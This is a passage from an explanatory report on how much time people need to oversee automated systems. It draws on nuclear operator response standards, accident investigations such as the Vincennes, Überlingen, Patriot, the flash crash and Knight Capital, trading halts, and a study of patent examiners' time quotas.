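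Crews could act in time and still miss required steps. They left out 33 of the 614 manipulations that their procedures specifically called for, or 5.4%, compared with a standard handbook's general rate of 0.3% for leaving out a step in a written procedure. Many of the omissions were minor housekeeping, and skipping one step could count as several errors. Faults that drew the fastest responses tended to have more omissions, perhaps because crews relied on memory instead of reading the procedure. With only eight faults to compare, this is weak evidence that haste caused the omissions.

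The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, wanted to endorse the 1994 edition as official guidance. Its independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, objected in *Proposed Final Regulatory Guide 1.164* (1995). They found "no technical basis" for the minimum times and no proof from simulator exercises that the times were cautious enough. Three members added that NRC staff had relied partly on simulator experiments that no independent reviewer had checked and whose data the staff had not seen.

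The standard remained in place despite the objection. Its current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time that manual actions require.

### Plants that changed the times

A minimum time offers no protection if a company can meet it by changing an assumption. The NRC warned in *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) that more companies were relying on operators in place of automatic equipment, or changing the times allowed for them to act, often without adequately considering human performance.

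At the Salem plant in New Jersey, operators had to switch the emergency cooling pumps to a new source of water when a storage tank ran low. The approved procedure already involved more than ten manual actions. In 1996, the company introduced an essentially new procedure, which assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small pipe break. The company lacked adequate evidence that operators could finish in time if a key valve failed to close. Its simulator could not reproduce that failure, and its analysis left out plausible operator errors that would have taken time to correct.

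In 1995, engineers at the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota discovered that an emergency pipe could not deliver enough river water after an earthquake when the river was low. The company planned for operators to shut off less important cooling. It assumed they would have time to do this because a canal would keep supplying water for at least an hour after an earthquake, although the canal was not designed to withstand one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took enforcement action.

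In both cases, the plan kept a person in a decisive role without good evidence that they would have enough time. The NRC held that operator action "cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection". It also cited a rule from the American standard that lets designers leave an action to operators only if one mistaken manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements.

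### What more automation seemed to be worth

In March 1982, the NRC estimated the benefit of replacing some operator actions with automatic ones. Its *Item B-17* gives the failure rates used in the estimate.

| | Operators fail | Automatic controls fail | Failures that automation prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after an accident begins, under high stress | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 10,000 | 99% |
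| Later, under less stress | 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 10,000 | 90% |

The NRC assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and the last column is calculated from the other two. It also assumed that operator error made up 40% of a plant's total risk, and that new rules would automate half of the operators' early actions and a fifth of their later ones.

On these assumptions, automation would prevent a total radiation dose of 7,800 person-rem, summed over everyone exposed. The cost for 143 plants was $72 million, mostly for equipment and installation, or about $9,200 per person-rem. This gave the issue medium priority.

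The NRC acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The estimated benefit depends heavily on how reliable the equipment is assumed to be. If automatic controls failed once in 1,000 times, they would still prevent 90% of early failures but do no better than operators later on, and the estimated benefit would fall by about two thirds.

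The NRC closed the issue in March 2000 without new requirements. By then, plants had better training, simulators that matched their own control rooms, and symptom-based procedures. These procedures reduce the time operators need by directing them to respond to what the instruments show, such as a falling water level, before they have worked out which fault caused it. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) supported the staff's argument that further automation would not be cost-effective under the existing rules, but called for a proper evaluation of the 1994 standard before the NRC endorsed it.

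### The chance that a crew is too late

A minimum time gives a yes-or-no answer, but crews vary, and some will be slower than expected. In 1984, G. W. Hannaman, A. J. Spurgin and Y. D. Lukic proposed a formula called the human cognitive reliability correlation, which estimates the probability that a crew has not yet responded after a given time. For a well-practised action it is:

> P(no response by time t) = exp(−[(t/T − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2)

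Here t is the time available and T is the median response time, by which half of crews have acted. The three numbers set the shape of the curve and change when the task requires crews to follow written rules or reason about an unfamiliar problem. In the version above, no crew responds before 70% of the median time has passed.

Analysts start with a typical median and adjust it for the circumstances:

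> T = typical median × (1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × (1 + K₃)

K₁ stands for the crew's experience, K₂ for stress and K₃ for the quality of the controls and displays. A value of zero leaves the median unchanged, and a positive value lengthens it. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) lists the usual values, such as 0.28 for a potential emergency and 0.78 for poor controls.

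Suppose a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has 79 seconds to shut it down by hand. Crews typically take 25 seconds, and the stress of a potential emergency raises the median to 32. The formula then gives a 0.3% chance that the crew acts too late. With poor controls, the median rises to 57 seconds and the chance to about 15%.

These precise results rest on uncertain data. In *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988) reported after simulator tests that the basic hypotheses were only "partially valid". A later version uses a different curve and, ideally, response times from the plant's own simulator. In its 2006 *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, the NRC objected that the data supporting this curve were proprietary. The data come from the same experiments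 that the three advisers criticized in 1995 and are still not public, according to Kancev and Hausherr.

The NRC evaluation also criticizes the later method for assuming that a crew with enough time will eventually reach the right diagnosis. The method therefore does not cover a crew that quickly becomes convinced of the wrong one. Extra time may not help such a crew, just as it would not have helped physicians who could not tell that their AI was wrong. If nobody has timed enough crews, analysts may have to ask operators how long they would take, and operators seldom know.

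Kancev and Hausherr compared the later method with an older one on 25 operator actions at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland. They changed only how they estimated the chance of a failed diagnosis. The total probability of failure rose from 0.45% to 5.3% for one action and fell from 1.4% to 0.34% for another. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage fell by about a third. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate enough to affect whether an action seems safe to leave to a person. Such failures are too rare to count, so the comparison cannot show which method is more accurate.

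### When there are only seconds

Drivers of automated cars have far less time than reactor operators. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer and brake for themselves within a lane. When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. If she does not respond, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before slowing the car to a stop with its hazard lights on. Before a planned limit, such as the end of a motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop even if she never responds. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves without waiting for her.

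In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed 25 studies, mostly in simulators, in which drivers took over in about three seconds on average. In their own simulator experiment, which tested non-urgent takeovers, the times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so some drivers would miss a ten-second limit. A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may also still not understand the traffic around her. The regulation does not depend on every driver being fast enough, because the car stops by default if the driver does not respond.

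The US Air Force has used an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Unlike nuclear safety systems, which act first and give people time to think afterwards, it lets the pilot act first. It waits until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have acted, so that it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. The pilot can also override it. In 2016, it saved a trainee who had lost consciousness in a tight turn.

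A defibrillator treats certain dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. A semi-automatic one in a public building determines whether a shock is appropriate, and a bystander presses the button. An implanted one acts alone because the patient may lose consciousness within seconds. Doctors set beforehand which heart rates it treats and how long it waits. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested these settings on 1,500 patients in *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming* (2012). One group's devices waited 60 seconds instead of 2.5 before treating moderately fast rhythms, and also waited longer at higher rates. These delays cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by about three quarters, with no sign of more deaths. Waiting may be better even when a device can act immediately, because some fast rhythms stop by themselves.

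### Faults with a known safe response

In all these cases, engineers or doctors decided in advance which danger the machine should detect and what it should do. They could give the machine the final decision in an emergency because they had already settled what counted as a good outcome. They also accepted some unnecessary interventions, since stopping a crane for no reason does much less harm than dropping its load.

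The safe response can still carry some risk. A reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, and another vehicle can hit a car that has stopped on a motorway. But people rarely dispute that shutting down or stopping is better than carrying on.

ONR does not apply the 30-minute rule to operator actions in severe accidents, which go beyond the faults designers planned for and what the safety systems can handle. In these accidents, operators have to work out what to do under the conditions in which the rule assumes they are most likely to make mistakes. ONR allows realistic time estimates for their actions, but advises great caution about relying on them to act early, because they have met such accidents only in exercises.

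The rule also deals with deadline pressure, not volume pressure. A control room crew may face hundreds of alarms, but they usually belong to one rare event, whereas the bank's reviewers had 10,000 cases to get through every day.

Many decisions about people, like those on suspicious payments, have no agreed safe response. A judge deciding whether to release a suspect before trial risks either allowing a new crime or detaining someone who would not have committed one. Engineers can build a system that defaults to release or detention when time runs out, but knowing how much time is available does not help them decide which mistake is worse.

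## Accident investigations: who decided when only seconds or minutes were left

Engineers can only estimate how long a crew will need in an emergency. After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct, almost to the second, what the machine recorded, what people believed and who took the final action. People have both overruled machines that were right and trusted machines that were wrong, so investigators have recommended very different remedies.

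### USS Vincennes: a correct machine and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and guided missiles, but the crew had to judge what kind of aircraft it was tracking. The missiles could not launch until the captain, Will Rogers, turned a key. This was prior approval, so if he had done nothing, the ship would not have fired.

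The timeline below comes from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which draws on the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

| Minutes after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The airliner takes off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also use |
| 3 | An operator reports a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
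| 4 | The crew tell their task force commander that they will fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away. One officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 5 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, and Rogers holds fire |
| 6–7 | An operator reports that the aircraft is descending. Rogers decides to fire 20 to 30 seconds later |
| 7 | The missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship |

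Rogers learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and one of his guns had jammed, so the ship was turning sharply at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at them.

According to the tapes, the airliner climbed steadily and never sent the fighter signal. The signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and was picked up because an operator had left his identification equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Another operator, by then convinced he was tracking a fighter, reported that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario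 fulfillment". Rogers's air-defence adviser passed on the false reports without checking the altitude on his own console. The large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The false report of a descent therefore did not come from relying on automation, although equipment that was easy to misread had started the confusion. The first official account presented the crew's version as fact. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had announced that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

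It is uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the false report might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably was not, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby ship, saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it harmless, but it was not heading for his ship.

The investigators blamed stress, lack of time, and Iran, which had let an airliner fly towards a battle. They found nobody on the ship culpable. Their verdict deserves less weight than the tapes because they belonged to the chain of command that had sent the ship there.

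Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, so the final decision stayed with the captain. He suggested displaying altitude on the large screens, making the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft, and including simulated airliners in exercises. These changes would reduce the time needed to decide. He also wanted airliners to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a ship's crew would probably not see them as a threat, so captains would face fewer such decisions.

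### The false alarm of 1983

Five years earlier, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had also trusted his expectations more than his equipment, and he was right. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Soviet investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

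Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman in the 1999 *Washington Post* article *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*. He had about five minutes to decide. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at that stage, because missiles launched from America would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Petrov admitted that his decision was partly a guess.

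Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was genuine. He could not launch anything, and popular accounts often overstate his role by describing him as the man who refused to launch a nuclear war. The Soviet leadership would have decided whether to retaliate, and in 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that retaliation would have required confirmation from several sources. The mission had an interest in making the system look safe, but Petrov's story does not show that its statement was wrong. Nobody knows what the leaders would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine. The public account rests largely on what Petrov and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, remembered years later, not on a published investigation.

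People are often kept in such systems because they know things that sensors do not detect. Petrov's knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably begin led him to the right answer. But background knowledge made the wrong answer more convincing to the crew of the Vincennes, who had received warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend and reports of F-14s at Bandar Abbas.

### Patriot: trained to trust the software

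In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017), killing three crew members. Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects and can fire without a further human decision. It misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile and the F-18 as a ballistic missile.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the accident summary that the British Ministry of Defence published in 2004. They believed they were firing in self-defence.

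Paul Scharre describes a different sequence for the F-18 in *Army of None* (2018). The battery's software was in automatic firing mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. When an apparent ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The officer meant this only as preparation, but nothing else was preventing automatic fire, and the battery fired. The operators still had a veto in principle, but to use it they would have had to realise almost at once that the order had led to a launch.

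The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found three main weaknesses. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had little information from other radars and were sometimes barely in contact with their own headquarters. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

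That design suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries in Iraq engaged only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. Even if the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft.

The actual share was lower but still alarming. The US Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which corresponds to two of eleven. This rate led the commander of the Army's air defence centre to request a separate study of human performance.

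The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which meant new software, displays and training. The training was essential because Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had declined, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Switching off automatic firing alone would have left the decision to people who were out of practice and still could not reliably tell friend from foe.

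More human control could also make Patriot less effective against missiles. The system probably destroyed all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board still favoured giving operators a larger role, because it expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time.

### Überlingen: two opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units exchange signals and instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves, so they make the final decision.

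BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, gives the following sequence.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe receives a conflict alert but cannot reach Zurich, which is responsible for both aircraft, by telephone |
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
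| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 33 | A pilot on the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

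The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended into each other's path.

The controller had too much work and noticed the danger too late, which turned a routine instruction into an emergency for two crews. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and he was also busy with a delayed flight to another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his screen without his knowledge, and the backup telephone line was faulty.

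BFU also blamed the rules for using TCAS, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory. According to *Überlingen*, a blog post by the aviation company MiGFlug, the pilot's guide called TCAS a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

Three months after the collision, BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller gives a contrary instruction, unless following TCAS would be too dangerous. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules accordingly in November 2003, and that Japan had asked for the same change after a near-collision in 2001.

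There are two good reasons to give TCAS precedence over the controller. First, checking an instruction with the controller could use up the seconds needed for the manoeuvre, as BFU warned. Second, TCAS gives the two crews complementary instructions, while a controller has to speak to them in turn and may not know what TCAS has told them. A rule that always favoured the controller would have made the Tupolev crew's choice correct, but the Boeing crew had received no instruction from him and would still have had to decide what to do about their TCAS warning.

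The reforms also put more people on duty. BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times. It also recommended that TCAS instructions appear automatically on controllers' equipment, so that controllers would not have to rely on a hurried radio message. More controllers make such emergencies less likely, and under the precedence rule, pilots know what to do if one happens.

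### The flash crash: a program that sold faster as trading grew

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of how it began. At 2:32 p.m., a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

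Trading volume was a worse guide than usual to how many buyers there were that day, because high-speed trading firms were quickly buying contracts and reselling them to each other, which The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls "hot potato" trading. For example, if these firms raise volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute by passing the same contracts around, the program's target doubles from 4,500 to 9,000 a minute, although nobody new wants to own the contracts. By 2:45, the price had fallen 5.1%, and orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

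At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. The exchange had set the conditions for the pause in advance, so nobody there had to decide on it that afternoon. The fund's program kept selling as prices recovered, until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

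A later version of *The Flash Crash* explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, as it does every morning. A person can't find out why a price has fallen in five seconds, but the pause gives other buyers' orders time to arrive before the next sale.

Other pauses made matters worse. Trading firms' own systems stopped buying and selling individual shares when prices moved too far, as their designers had intended. Everyone else could still trade, but with far fewer buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled them. A pause gives people time only if it stops everyone, because if only the buyers stop, the remaining sellers have to accept almost any price.

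Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders ahead of slower traders. The official 2010 account is incomplete. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he never meant to carry out, and he pleaded guilty to related charges in 2016.

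### Knight Capital: 45 minutes to find the switch

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sends its customers' orders to exchanges. Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which activated an old function that could not detect when an order was complete. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute it took to stop the orders.

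People at Knight had time to prevent this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, staff tried to diagnose the fault while the orders continued. According to the SEC's settlement order, one attempted repair made the problem worse because staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* adds that Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not stop orders when the firm exceeded its own financial limits.

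The remedy was a pre-trade limit, under which the broker's software checks each order before sending it and blocks any that would exceed a preset amount. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in the shares of 80 companies. If that position had grown evenly, an automatic ceiling of $400 million would have stopped the buying after about five minutes, without anyone having to understand the fault.

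US regulators had already required such controls. According to Seward & Kissel's *SEC fines Knight Capital 12 million in first ever market access rule enforcement action*, the SEC adopted the rule in 2010 and first enforced it against Knight. The main lesson is therefore that a limit is useless unless it is connected to the machine. People also have to set the limit in advance, low enough to prevent most of the loss but high enough not to block genuine customers.

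### Do trading halts help?

Prices recovered just after the five-second pause on 6 May 2010, but they might have been about to turn anyway, so this one case cannot show that the pause caused the recovery. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reproduces the regulators' view that a pause gives traders time to reconsider and to reset their algorithms. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

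In June 2010, US regulators introduced a longer pause for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a five-minute halt whenever a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators later replaced the halt with price bands that move with the market. Shares cannot trade outside their band, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

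The main objection to halts is that traders who expect one will rush to sell before it starts, which would push the price to the threshold and trigger the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994).

China's experience in January 2016 fits the theory. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. After the 15-minute halt, sellers knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. But investors were also worried about China's economy and currency, so the magnet effect may explain only part of the fall. The authorities suspended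 the rule after the second closure.

In the United States, share prices fell far enough on four days in March 2020 to halt the whole market for 15 minutes each time. A working group of exchanges and other financial firms concluded in 2021 that these halts had apparently calmed the market without causing harm, but its members had helped design and run the system they were judging.

Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath used stronger evidence in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), comparing many pauses in individual US shares with similar price movements that did not lead to a pause. Traders behaved differently when a pause was likely, which supports part of the magnet theory. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders work out what a share was worth. But they did not calm the market. Prices fluctuated more afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

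A trading halt can therefore improve a decision even if the people making it are no calmer. Its value depends on whether new information or new buyers arrive during the halt.

### Why the reforms point in different directions

| Case | Time available | Who made the final decision | Direction of reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Under 4 minutes once the captain knew | The captain | Better information for the same person |
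| Patriot | About a minute for the Tornado | The crew for the Tornado, the software for the F-18 | Towards the person |
| Überlingen | 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions | The pilots | Towards the machine |
| Flash crash | 13 minutes before the pause | Trading programs | Towards a pause |
| Knight Capital | No fixed deadline, but losses grew for 45 minutes | The order software | Towards advance limits |

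The Defense Science Board wanted more human control after the Tornado was shot down, while BFU wanted less after Überlingen. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act and the pilots over Überlingen had about half that, but the recommendations differed because of the information each system had and the action it could take. TCAS had the positions of both aircraft and could give the two crews compatible instructions. Patriot could not reliably recognise a friendly aircraft, and its response was to destroy whatever it had detected.

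Unlike pilots, who cannot pause two aircraft in mid-air, exchanges can stop all trading for five seconds and cancel some trades afterwards. Knight's orders did damage because there were so many of them, so a limit on the total would have been more useful than having a person approve each one, which nobody could have done 1,500 times a second.

### The cases that nobody investigates

Accident reports are a biased sample because investigators study failures. They rarely examine emergencies that a fast machine resolved, or disasters that a person prevented by taking time to think.

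Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, machines would fail 10 times and people would fail 50 times. If machines make the decisions, investigators see 10 accidents, and in some of them a person would clearly have done better. If they respond by giving every decision to people, accidents rise to 50. When people make the decisions, investigators see only human failures and can make the same mistake in the other direction.

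The US Navy's experience in the Gulf shows how the most recent failure can shape a reform. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's crew had not fired at the aircraft. The Navy then gave its commanders revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty lists the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision to fire on the airliner 14 months later.

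The Vincennes investigation also briefly mentions a success. On 2 July, the day before the airliner was shot down, the crew of USS Halsey warned off an Iranian F-14 that might have been a threat. Nobody produced a minute-by-minute timeline of that encounter. Warnings could also be dangerous. In June, a British Airways flight followed an American warship's instruction to turn and immediately came close to hitting another civilian aircraft.

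Petrov's case is unusual because it became famous although nothing happened. It is a different kind of biased sample, because people retell the story of an officer who rightly distrusted a false alarm but don't hear about the officers who handled routine alarms correctly. The case cannot show how often a person in his position would be right, or how an officer with the same instincts would have reacted to a real attack.

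To compare people and machines fairly, investigators would need records of every alarm, including the ones that ended well. The Defense Science Board came closer than most by comparing two mistaken firings with nine missile engagements and 41,000 sorties, but it did not publish how often operators had correctly held fire. Stock exchanges record every order, so Hautsch and Horvath could compare trading pauses with similar price movements that did not trigger a pause.

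## Office records: what happens when reviewers get less time per case

Offices that process applications and claims keep the complete records that accident investigators lack. Their staff rarely face an immediate deadline. A patent application can wait years for a decision, but the examiner has little time to spend on it because so many others are waiting. *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) have an average of about 20 hours per application. In that time, they must read the application, search for earlier inventions, write a decision and answer the applicant's arguments.

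### Promotions that cut the hours

The USPTO expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets per application. The allowance falls by almost half between GS-7, a junior grade, and GS-14.

| Grade | Hours for an application on compound tools | Hours for an application on artificial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 |
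| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 |

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), used these promotions to measure how having less time affects decisions. They matched patent applications with staff records obtained through freedom of information requests. Their main analysis covers 1.16 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. It compares each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results do not depend on whether strict or lenient examiners get promoted.

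| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | Up 10.3 to 18.6 |
| Share of rejections that were for obviousness | 45.4% | Down 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | 54.6% | Down 2.0 to 5.1 |
| US patents that the European and Japanese offices also allowed | 44.2% | Down 7.0 |

Where the table gives a range, the smaller change is the estimate that accounts for the examiner's years of experience. Rejections for obviousness take the most time, because the examiner often has to combine several earlier works to show that the invention was an obvious next step.

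Less time led to more grants because US law presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner must grant the patent unless she can state a reason to refuse. She still makes the final decision, but she finds fewer reasons to refuse when she has less time.

The European and Japanese patent offices apply similar rules and spend more on each application, so their decisions suggest what American examiners might have decided with more time. Examiners would have granted most of their GS-14 patents at GS-7 too, so the additional patents must have been considerably weaker than the rest for the average to fall by seven points. However, a foreign refusal does not prove that a US patent is invalid, and the comparison covers only inventions whose owners applied in all three places.

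### Did the hours cause the change?

Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, so a promoted examiner should not receive easier ones. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using two application characteristics that examiners cannot influence. The share of applications already filed abroad did not change meaningfully with promotion, and the share from large organisations stayed flat from GS-11 upwards.

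Grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again as examiners stayed in the same grade. Growing experience would not produce such jumps. Higher pay does not explain them either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, when their time per case stays the same.

Lighter supervision is harder to rule out. The last two promotions let examiners sign some or all of their own decisions, and they might have become less careful when fewer decisions needed approval. But grants also rose after earlier promotions, which did not formally change supervision, and the most time-consuming types of rejection declined the most. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may informally relax their checks before the last two promotions. Time pressure is still the most plausible main cause.

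If every examiner had as many hours per case as those at GS-7, the patent office would grant an estimated 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### What more hours would cost

More time per application also means a longer queue or a larger staff. Lemley, in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), argued that stricter examination would not be worth the money, because owners license or litigate very few patents. Frakes and Wasserman later reached the opposite conclusion. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million. The disagreement is partly about how many lawsuits better examination would prevent.

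The USPTO gave examiners about 9% more time on average in 2019. According to the office, the number of decisions that broke patentability rules fell from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023. GAO objected that the office had not rigorously tested whether the extra time caused the drop. Examiners in GAO's focus groups still said they had too little time, while USPTO officials said adding more would bring diminishing returns.

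The office has since raised its output targets. Its director testified that the backlog of unexamined applications peaked at almost 838,000 in January 2025 and fell to 788,229 by the end of September 2025 (Squires, 2026). The target for September 2026 was a backlog of about 688,000. Automated drafting could make such targets harder to meet. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

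Since October 2025, US patent examiners have had to meet 100% of their output target to earn a "fully successful" rating, up from 95%, according to the USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). An examiner who worked exactly at the old minimum now has 5% less time per application. Some examiners told Robertson that quality would slip (*As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow*, 2025).

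The office now also requires supervisors to review every senior examiner's first decision on an application before it goes out, and to carry out at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter instead of two. This could catch more mistakes, but it gives supervisors many more cases to review.

### How a quota turns approval into a signature

Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to check a machine's recommendations. Agreeing takes her two minutes, while overruling takes 20 because she has to write down her reasons. If her quota is 100 cases a day, she can overrule at most eight. At 150 cases she can overrule three, and at 180 she can meet the quota only by agreeing every time. The organisation still requires her approval before it acts, but her signature no longer shows that she considered refusing.

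A quota pushes reviewers towards whichever decision takes less work. At the patent office, that means granting the application, which requires almost no written justification, but at an insurance company it may mean denying the claim.

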